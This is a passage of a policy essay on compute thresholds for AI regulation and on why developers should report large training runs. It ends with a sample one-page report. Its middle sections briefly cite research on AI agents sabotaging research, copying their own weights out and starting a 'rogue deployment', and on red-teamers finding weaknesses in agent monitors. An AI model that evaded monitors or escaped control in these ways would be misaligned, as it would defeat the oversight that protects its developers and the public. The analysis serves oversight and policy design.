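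Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it falls under the general rule. But a model must produce many attempts at a task before the algorithm can reward the good ones, and producing them can take more compute than learning from them. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move in its practice games and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from the move. They would count both, because the practice games depended on the model's state at the time.

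The European Commission's rule on generated data appears to lead to the same answer. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the compute used to generate all of it, including any samples the developer later throws away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose each sample has 1,000 tokens and the model that generates them is the one in training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since there is no error to carry back. Generating the samples therefore takes 200,000 operations per parameter, while training on the best ten takes 60,000. A rule that counted only the compute used to change the weights would miss more than three quarters of the total.

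Compute used to generate data that anyone can access does not count, because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and report different totals, because one generated the data privately and the other downloaded it. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the compute used to generate any reusable data. They argued that such data is much like any other dataset and that auditors would struggle to trace its origin, although they acknowledged that the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count. A developer that buys private generated data may not know how much compute the seller used.

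Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, raises a similar question. The European Commission does not count the compute that trained the larger model, even though much of the small model's ability comes from that model. Lawmakers could include this compute to make the total follow ability more closely, but the same large run would then count again for every small model based on it. The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train separate reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

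**Abandoned runs.** The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions of a model, and the European Commission leaves out failed experiments that contribute only lessons for the staff. Suppose a run goes wrong, and on day 60 engineers return to a checkpoint from day 50 and train for another 50 days. The final weights contain 100 days of training, but the chips ran for 110. A developer using the hardware formula has to subtract the ten lost days. A regulator might prefer to count them if it is interested in how developers use their clusters rather than in the finished model.

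**Merged models.** Developers sometimes combine the weights of several models into one. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that were combined. Erben and colleagues add that if the models share a base, the base should count only once. For example, if a base model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and three specialised versions each took a further 2 × 10²⁴, the merged model's total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding up the three versions' full totals would count the base three times and give 6.6 × 10²⁵.

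The advice conflicts when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. If ten models used 10²⁵ FLOP each, the total is 10²⁶ under the European Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 10²⁵, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities, though they recognise that this could hide a lot of compute. The Frontier Model Forum treats the parts as one model, and counts all their compute, if the developer trained them together after joining them. By this test, a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter are two models, even if users only see them as one product.

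**Later versions from the same developer.** The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as work on the same model, so the model's total compute can cross a threshold months after release. Researchers who count models also have to decide whether later versions are separate models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, as one.

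**Changes by another company.** Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that continued training all of the model's weights would reach that figure after about 5.2 trillion tokens. Few modifications are that large, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly for the future.

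If the company does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original belongs to the EU's most heavily regulated class of models, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP otherwise. A company working on a very large model could therefore face a lower limit because it lacked information about the original. Lawmakers who adopt a rule like this also need to decide how to treat a model that several companies improve in turn, each using less than a third of the original's compute.

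### Forecasting a crossing before training starts

The European Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the large pretraining run begins. The estimate improves as plans become firmer. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer knows the most compute it could have available 3 to 12 months ahead, and has a rough idea of the model's size and training data 1 to 3 months ahead. In the last few weeks, it does small trial runs, which show what utilisation to expect. It commits the chips between two weeks and a few days before the start, and by then it can estimate the total with high confidence.

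Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, and reserves 50,000 H100s for 60 days. The model formula gives 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, which would take the cluster about 42 days at 40% utilisation. If the developer uses the remaining 18 days for reinforcement learning at the same utilisation, the total would be about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecast based on pretraining alone would wrongly put the run below 10²⁶ FLOP.

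From the trial runs, the developer might estimate utilisation of 35% to 45%, which would give a total of between 9.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the full 60 days. It would then know before starting the run that the total might cross 10²⁶ FLOP. It could be sure of crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the run would pass within a week.

Hardware faults add little to the uncertainty. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Changes of plan add more, since a developer that likes its early results may extend the reinforcement learning. Forecasting is hardest for a developer that updates its model continuously, because there is no final run to plan. It can still estimate when its total compute will reach the threshold by projecting its monthly use forward.

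## Setting the threshold and keeping it current

Governments have mostly set their thresholds at 10²³, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials chose these numbers by looking at the models of the day and deciding which ones to cover, so the numbers go out of date as the industry changes. No experiment has shown that models become dangerous at any of these thresholds.

### Where the three numbers come from

The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP to cover the next generation of models. No model then on the market had used that much compute. GPT-4 had probably taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The figure was provisional, and the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set a lasting definition and keep it up to date. California adopted the same figure in its 2025 law.

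European lawmakers set their threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, to cover the strongest models already in use. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms serious enough to spread across the EU.

The lowest number, 10²³, has had two uses. The European Commission treats it as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. By the formula 6 × P × D, it is roughly the compute in FLOP needed to train a model with a billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The US order applied the same number to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Officials feared that these models could help someone design a pathogen, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed all of them because they are much smaller than chatbots.

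### How many models will cross each line

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how much compute the world would spend on training and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

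Epoch AI built a similar forecast from six inputs, including spending on the largest cluster, the number of notable models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest run. The first model in its records above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If past trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Growth at a constant rate between those two figures would give about 120 at the start of 2029, within Kumar and Manning's range.

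The forecast depends heavily on investment. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only 61 models pass 10²⁶ by 2030. In its aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion and 528 models pass. Even the middle scenario assumes a $200 billion cluster. The researchers lowered their investment figures to get there because the first version implied unreasonable electricity demand.

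These counts are also incomplete, especially for low thresholds. Epoch AI's forecast covers only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, of which 156 were notable. The forecast also treats a base model and its later versions as one model, so a law that required a report for each version would produce more reports than the forecast suggests.

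Whether 300 models are too many depends on what the rules require for each one. A small office could read 300 short notices over several years, particularly as many would come from the same few companies, but it could not carry out 300 thorough safety reviews. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold.

### The same ability for less compute

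Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so if a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, one with the same ability will later need far less. Raising the threshold would let more of these later models go unreported.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, then related each model's position on the scale to its training compute:

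ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much ability a given increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because members of a family share the same training methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep ability the same as b rises, ln(compute) must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. The compute needed for the same ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly six.

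At that rate, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP now would require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The estimate is very uncertain because each model family gives a different k. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold fall each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least. They also lacked the data to check whether efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs.

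| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost reaches 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 20 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

Leading developers have usually used these savings to train stronger models, not to train equally capable ones with less compute. But by the same estimate, a developer that never increased its compute would still gain about 0.3 points of ability a year. The frontier as a whole has gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A company could therefore hold every run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, make more than half of the frontier's usual progress, and never have to file a report under a law with a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

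### What a 10²⁶ law now covers

In December 2026 it became clear that something like this was already happening. Kaplan disclosed that some Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier. Most of Anthropic's releases that year were below that level, and IT之家 reported that many took much less compute.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*. Even a law with the broadest definition of training compute would therefore have missed these models, so the miss can't be explained by Anthropic having counted only pretraining.

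Anthropic did not say which models were above the threshold. In the same LessWrong discussion, commenter Vladimir Nesov thought that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since would cut this to about a third. If so, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the next efficient copy would fall just below the threshold.

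The effect on a 10²⁶ law depends on whether its duties apply to individual models or to developers. Suppose a company trains four models in a year, using 3 × 10²⁵, 6 × 10²⁵, 8 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It files one report if the law covers only models above the threshold, and four if the law covers every significant model from any developer that has trained one above the threshold. A second company that trains only models of the three smaller sizes files nothing under either version, however capable those models are.

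Tying duties to the developer therefore solves much of the problem for companies like Anthropic, provided at least one of their models is above the threshold. It also deals with distillation. If a developer keeps a very large model for internal use and sells only a small imitation of it, the large model keeps the developer covered even though the small one falls below the threshold.

But this works only if lawmakers apply it throughout the law. A statute can define a "frontier developer" by its largest run and still require safety or accident reports only for "frontier models". For example, IT之家 reported McCandlish as saying that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Lawmakers also need to decide how long a developer stays covered after its last large run. Three years would be safer than one,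 since a company may keep improving and selling models based on that run.

Neither version helps with a newcomer that trains efficiently, which is the best argument for a lower threshold. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, so the lower threshold would cover more of its models that a higher one would miss.

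David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in a draft bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he added that training leading models takes roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, and that compliance costs would favour rich laboratories over small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

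Sacks is right about the trend, since a well-funded start-up can already afford the chip time for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the price is falling. But Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with 10²⁷, because frontier models had used less than a tenth of that. The size test Anthropic recommends would answer most of the remaining objection if lawmakers set it high enough.

### Hooker's critique, and the reply that a threshold is only a filter

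In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for any fixed compute threshold to identify the dangerous models.

Part of the evidence came from small models that outperformed large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, which was less than a year older and had 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion. The models differed less in training compute than in size because Meta used far more data. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. That is close to the gain expected from a year of progress under Ho and colleagues' later estimate.

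Hooker also pointed out that much of a model's usefulness comes from techniques that add little or nothing to training compute, such as giving it tools or letting it reason at length before answering. Scaling laws also predict a model's loss much better than its particular abilities. Governments therefore had no good evidence that the risks they feared would appear at 10²⁶ FLOP rather than at some other point. If governments used compute at all, Hooker wanted the threshold to move with the range of models released each year and to be one part of a wider index of risk.

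Heim and Koessler give the standard reply, which is that compute is only a first filter. This is a good answer to the half of the critique about large models that turn out to be harmless, because their developers have only filled in an unnecessary form.

The filter argument is a poor answer to the objection that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. A medical screening test can wrongly flag many healthy people because a second test will clear them, but the sick people it misses never get a second test. Models below a compute threshold don't get a second check either, so the filter argument holds only if few dangerous models fall below the line.

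Reinforcement learning has made that condition harder to meet. Every model in Ho and colleagues' study that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. Lawmakers can count reinforcement learning compute toward the total, but it seems to add more ability per FLOP than pretraining did, so the old relationship between a model's compute and its ability no longer holds.

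Inference compute is harder to deal with, because nobody uses it until training is over. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally limits how much compute a model may use on a test task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models could solve harder tasks with higher limits, and that the frontier appeared to move at a different speed. A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much compute its user gives it. With enough inference compute, a model below the threshold may do things that officials expected only from models above it.

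That budget limits who can do this. A criminal with a few thousand dollars can't buy much extra ability this way, while the developer has a whole cluster and can run an unreleased model for as long as it likes. The danger that a training threshold misses is therefore greatest inside the large companies, which is another reason to tie the duty to the developer. The filter argument holds up reasonably well for a rule of that kind, but Kaplan's disclosure comes close to defeating the case for a rule that applies to each model separately and starts at 10²⁶.

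### Ways to update the number

Lawmakers need to know whether they want a threshold to rise or fall before they choose how to revise it. They should divide it by about six each year if they want it to follow a fixed level of ability, or multiply it by about 4.6, the growth rate in Epoch AI's middle scenario, if they want it to follow the largest runs. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years under the first policy and 2.1 × 10²⁷ under the second, more than 700 times higher.

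Whether the threshold should fall or rise over time depends on the danger that reporting is meant to address. Some dangers persist as models improve. If a certain level of ability lets an amateur make a biological weapon, it will still do so when models with that ability are cheap to train. The threshold for these dangers has to fall, until so many people can reach it that reporting becomes pointless. Other dangers come from abilities nobody has seen before, which will mostly appear in the strongest new models. If reporting is meant to warn of these, the threshold can rise, because defenders and officials have had time to study what older models can do.

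**Scheduled revision.** The law could require officials to review the threshold every year. To still cover today's 10²⁶-level models at the next review, the threshold would have to start at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ with yearly reviews, or 2.8 × 10²⁴ with reviews every two years. Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ would last about 15 months by this reckoning.

A sudden jump in progress could justify an early review. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale of ability could detect a doubling in the speed of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the speed had not changed. The scale is therefore reliable enough to prompt officials to review the threshold, but not to change it automatically.

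A law could set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would give a regulator a steady workload.

This has two serious drawbacks. First, one company could move the threshold for everyone. A single run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would raise it to 5 × 10²⁶, and models that were at the frontier the month before would no longer be covered. Second, officials would need to know the size of the largest run, but most developers keep their figures secret. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. If a regulator made the same mistake about the largest run, it would set the threshold too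 high and miss the most efficient developers. Publishing one number each January, based on confidential reports, would at least let companies know whether the threshold applied to them.

**Designation by a regulator.** Officials can also bring particular models under the rules, whatever their compute. The European Commission has this power, and may consider a model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it. Designation can cover capable models trained with less compute than the threshold. But it usually comes too late to help pause a training run, because officials must first learn that the model exists and find out what it can do.

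This discretion also makes companies nervous. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that one early objection to the FRONTIER Act was that the regulator could move its thresholds and use them against developers who publish their weights. He dismissed this objection, arguing that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also promise never to restrict anyone's release. But the worry about discretion is fair, and lawmakers could reduce it by listing the grounds for designation, requiring written reasons and letting the developer appeal.

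The EU treats its 10²⁵ threshold as a **rebuttable presumption**. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. This makes a low threshold easier to accept, because harmless models can be exempted. It does not help with capable models below the threshold, since their developers have no reason to come forward. It also makes more sense for burdensome duties than for a simple notice, which may take less work to file than the rebuttal.

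A model could be covered if it passed either a compute threshold or a certain score on agreed tests. This is the most direct way to cover capable models trained with less compute. The law would have to specify how much inference compute the tests allow, because AISI's results show that a tight limit makes a model look weaker than it is. Because test scores come late, a sensible compromise would be for developers to test checkpoints once a training run passes some lower amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and to report as soon as a checkpoint reaches the score.

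**If only the legislature can change the threshold**, companies can plan around it and no official can tighten it quietly, but updates are slow. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass a bill before anything changes. Lawmakers may soon have an occasion to do so, since the governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If a bill took two years, the threshold would end up about 36 times too high to keep covering models of the same ability.

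The EU has a faster procedure that keeps elected politicians involved. The Commission can amend the threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. For a duty only to give notice, that seems a better balance than waiting for a new law. A reasonable design would set the initial threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, cover all their significant models once they had crossed it, and give the regulator a narrow power to designate newcomers that the threshold missed.

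## Why developers should have to report large runs, and the case against

Reporting takes staff time and gives officials information that rivals and spies would want. Lawmakers who require reporting should be able to say what an authority could do with the reports that it couldn't do without them.

### What only developers know

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Much of this improvement was not visible to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three models that finished training between July and October and were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models in their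 research. thezvi noted that someone who looked only at the released models could have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

Outsiders learn even basic facts by chance. After Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article, Anthropic contacted him and told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a note of his quoted by Willison (2025).

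Companies volunteer some information, but they choose what to leave out. OpenAI released its pretraining losses after deciding that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. METR read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers shared internal information on terms that let any of them withdraw silently before approving its release.

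Developers know things that outsiders don't, which is a strong reason to require reports, but it doesn't justify reports that give only the size of a run. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so officials who received only FLOP totals would have missed the acceleration.

### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that powerful AI can do harm before it is released. Crash tests before sale work for cars because the main danger is to buyers, but spies or criminals can steal an unreleased AI model's weights, and employees can misuse the model in secret. A model working as an agent may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company.

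METR's review of the four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) provides some evidence for the last danger. It examined whether the conditions existed for a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small one. They could not have made it hard to shut down, but METR expected this to become easier within months.

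Advance notice helps most against theft. Once a model exists, someone can steal its stored weights even if training stops. An authority that hears of a run in advance can ask about security before there is anything to steal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

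Notice of a large run helps less against misuse by staff or misbehavior by AI agents, which officials can't observe from outside the company. They can only ask who will have access to the model and how the company will monitor staff and agents.

### Time to prepare, and a plan in writing

Some tests need government experts. Judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or chemical weapon may require classified knowledge, as METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) points out. Officials need time to find those experts, arrange secure access and agree on a method. If they start only when the model is finished, they either delay a harmless product or leave a dangerous one unsecured while they work.

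Preparing defences takes much longer. Anthropic (2026) warned in its June policy framework that disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take years to build. A month's notice of a three-month run gives officials four months before it ends. In that time they can prepare tests and perhaps warn the operators of vulnerable computer systems, but they can't build a vaccine stockpile. For slow defences, a series of reports matters more than a single one because it shows officials how quickly models' abilities are growing.

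A written report also makes the developer settle its safeguards in advance. It is easy to promise before a run to stop if a test goes badly, but three months and hundreds of millions of dollars later, managers have a strong incentive to decide that the test was flawed. Belfield compares such a report to the safety cases that operators of nuclear power plants must submit, and argues that writing one would add little work because developers already assess risks when they plan a run.

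A company that expects officials to hold it to its commitments may write vague ones that can't be broken, such as a promise to "take appropriate measures". *From Principles to Rules* (2024) favours specific reporting duties for a related reason, because companies' concern for their intellectual property can conflict with the public interest. It also considers regulators capable of setting out such requirements in detail. The law would then need penalties for false answers, which Anthropic's framework supports.

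### Purpose, and what to ask instead

Asking developers what a large training run is for would be informative for a model that predicts crop yields, but would reveal little about a frontier model. An honest developer could write "to build a more capable general-purpose model", which is true of every frontier training run. The developer may not know what customers will do with the model, and the same ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders.

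Officials would learn more from narrower questions about the developer's plans. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest asking whether the developer intends the model for offensive cyber operations or is training it for particular biological abilities, and who it expects to use the model. A developer can answer these questions before training, and a false answer would be a clear breach.

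Developers should separately report when staff will start using the model internally, how many will use it, and for what. The most important use is building the next model. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and had some part in more than 90%. METR had earlier suggested a simpler indicator, the ratio of research spending on compute to spending on staff. Kaplan has proposed that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor, as IT之家 reported. To check whether a company had waited, an authority would need to know when training ended and when internal use began.

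**Expected abilities** are harder to report. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom thezvi quoted, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which pretraining loss. A developer can still forecast a range of scores on named tests. The authority can use the forecast to choose its own tests. If a developer's models repeatedly beat its forecasts, the developer has shown that it doesn't understand what it is building.

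Officials can use a run's **planned size** to estimate how long they have to act, but a single compute total can mislead them. Epoch AI found signs that reinforcement learning adds far more ability per FLOP than pretraining, so the developer should report the compute for each separately.

### Safeguards in figures

Nearly every developer could truthfully say that it secures its weights, tests its models and monitors its agents. A useful report would give enough detail to tell good safeguards from poor ones.

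Anthropic's monitoring figures show what that could look like. The company studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, and a slower, later check of the records flagged one or two cases per thousand. Infobae also reported that the company used 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of July.

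A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss bad behavior. METR reported that outsiders who attacked the monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks found new weaknesses each time. Developers should therefore have to state on the form what share of agent activity their monitors cover, how quickly the monitors react, and who last tried to evade them.

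On security, an authority needs to know who can copy the weights, when outsiders last tested the defences, and whether the company has fixed the problems they found. On testing, it needs to know what each test covered and when it took place. The developer's conditions for stopping a run matter most to an authority that might later order a pause. If the developer has written that it would halt at a certain test result, and the run has reached that result, officials can begin by asking why the developer hasn't halted.

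### Before training, during it or before release

If developers must report a run before training begins, they give notice when plans are easiest to change, but also when they know least about the model beyond its planned size. During the run, they can test checkpoints and report results instead of forecasts. Just before release, they have the best information, but the company may already have been using the model internally for some time. The first of Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training in July, so officials who relied on notice at release would have waited more than three months to learn about it.

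Anthropic's framework recommends public risk reports every six months, which would cover internal models if they were substantially riskier than the released ones. These reports are useful for describing a company's overall position, but they are too infrequent to give notice of individual runs, because a company can train several models between reports. Anthropic finished training three in about four months.

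Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a date or a model's abilities should trigger a report, but the two work well together. A developer could file a short notice 30 days before training and send an update if the plan changes, a test result crosses a stated level or a safeguard fails. It would then report its final test results before wide internal use of the model, rather than waiting for release.

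Belfield expects that a requirement to give notice could develop into a requirement to get approval, as for rocket launches. This would be a much heavier duty, because officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, and a slow office would hold up harmless runs. METR more cautiously suggested requiring review before training only if tests indicated that serious risk was imminent. Developers should be free to start on the planned date unless an official with a separate legal power stops them.

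### The case against

Developers object most strongly to giving away trade secrets. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, since a leak could increase the danger that reporting is meant to reduce.

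Kolt and colleagues would limit the damage by sending details of development only to government, and sharing information about risks with other developers that contribute their own. But the details sent to government would include the model's architecture, reward functions and training techniques. That is too much for a routine notice, because these details would be very valuable to a thief and officials can assess a run's timing, security and stopping conditions without them.

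A government database covering every frontier run would attract attackers even if it left out the training recipes. METR, which handles developers' confidential information, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive material with the developer. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, companies would tell the agency what kinds of weakness their security tests had found and whether they had fixed them, but would hand over detailed security documents only on request. An agency shouldn't receive even a short form until it can protect it, so lawmakers should fund its security before the reporting duty begins.

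The cost to **smaller firms** depends on the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $210 million. If a report took $200,000 of staff time, it would add about 0.1% to that cost. The same report would add nearly 3% to the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic would exempt all developers except those that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That protects small firms, but it also exempts a start-up that spends $900 million a year on AI research and development and has no revenue.

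In the United States, companies may also object that a reporting requirement is **compelled speech**. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, although courts give lawmakers more room to require plain facts about a product than opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech. Planned FLOP and test dates are facts, but a statement that the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable is closer to an opinion. A form limited to factual questions would therefore be easier to defend in court, though no one can be sure how judges would treat it.

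A more basic complaint is that a report is only paperwork, which a careless company can fill in as well as a careful one. The quality of existing reports gives this some support. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought had little value as evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Filing a report doesn't make a model safe, but it lets critics check the developer's reasoning, which is how METR found these faults.

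Reporting could even make testing worse, because a developer that must disclose bad results may prefer not to look for them, as Kolt and colleagues note. They suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, says that compliance should not give a company immunity under state law. A narrow rule could address most of both concerns. The law would require a minimum set of tests and would not punish a developer merely for honestly reporting a bad result, but people harmed by the model could still sue.

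Finally, a focus on large runs may draw **attention away from small models**. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and criminals can already misuse models that anyone can download. Reading the reports need not take much time. An official who spent a week on each could read 30 in less than a working year. But specialists in fields such as biology are in short supply, and an agency would be making a mistake if it assigned all of them to frontier models. Reports of accidents and misuse should cover models of every size.

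### A one-page report

The report below is for an invented run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 87 days. The range given for the total allows for utilisation between 35% and 45%. The developer files the report on 30 January 2027.

| Field | What the developer writes | Why an authority needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts and site | Example AI, on a cluster rented from Example Cloud in Ohio. A duty officer answers at all hours. | Officials must be able to reach someone who can stop the run. |
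| Size | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (range 2.6 to 3.4): 2 × 10²⁶ for pretraining and 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning. | The total shows that the duty applies. The split helps officials judge likely ability. |
| Dates | Start 1 March. Pretraining ends 28 April and training ends 27 May. | Officials can see how long they have to prepare. |
| Intended uses | General assistant and coding agent. No offensive cyber use and no specialised biological training. | A later change of plan would require an update. |
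| Internal use | From 10 June, 300 researchers will use it to help build the next model. The current model leads about 30% of research work. | Risk may begin on this date, well before release. |
| Expected abilities | 60% to 75% on a named set of hacking tasks. The current model scores 48%. | Officials can choose tests now and check the forecast later. |
| Security | Two people must approve any copy of the weights. Outsiders tested the defences in November, and two of their seven findings remain open. | The company can fix the weaknesses before there are weights to steal. |
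| Tests | Hacking, biology, autonomous research and evasion of monitoring, at 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and after training. Final results by 5 June. | Results arrive during the run and before internal use. |
| Conditions for stopping | A score above 80% on the hacking tasks, an unapproved copy of the weights, or an hour without monitoring. The head of security can halt the run alone. | The promise is specific enough for officials to tell if the company breaks it. |
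| Updates | Within three days if the forecast total leaves the stated range, internal use moves forward or the run meets a condition for stopping. | Officials would otherwise be relying on an old plan. |

A public version could omit the site, the open security findings and the exact stopping scores. Under Anthropic's rules for public documents, the developer would have to note what kind of information it had removed.

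## Writing the reporting duty: what existing and proposed laws require

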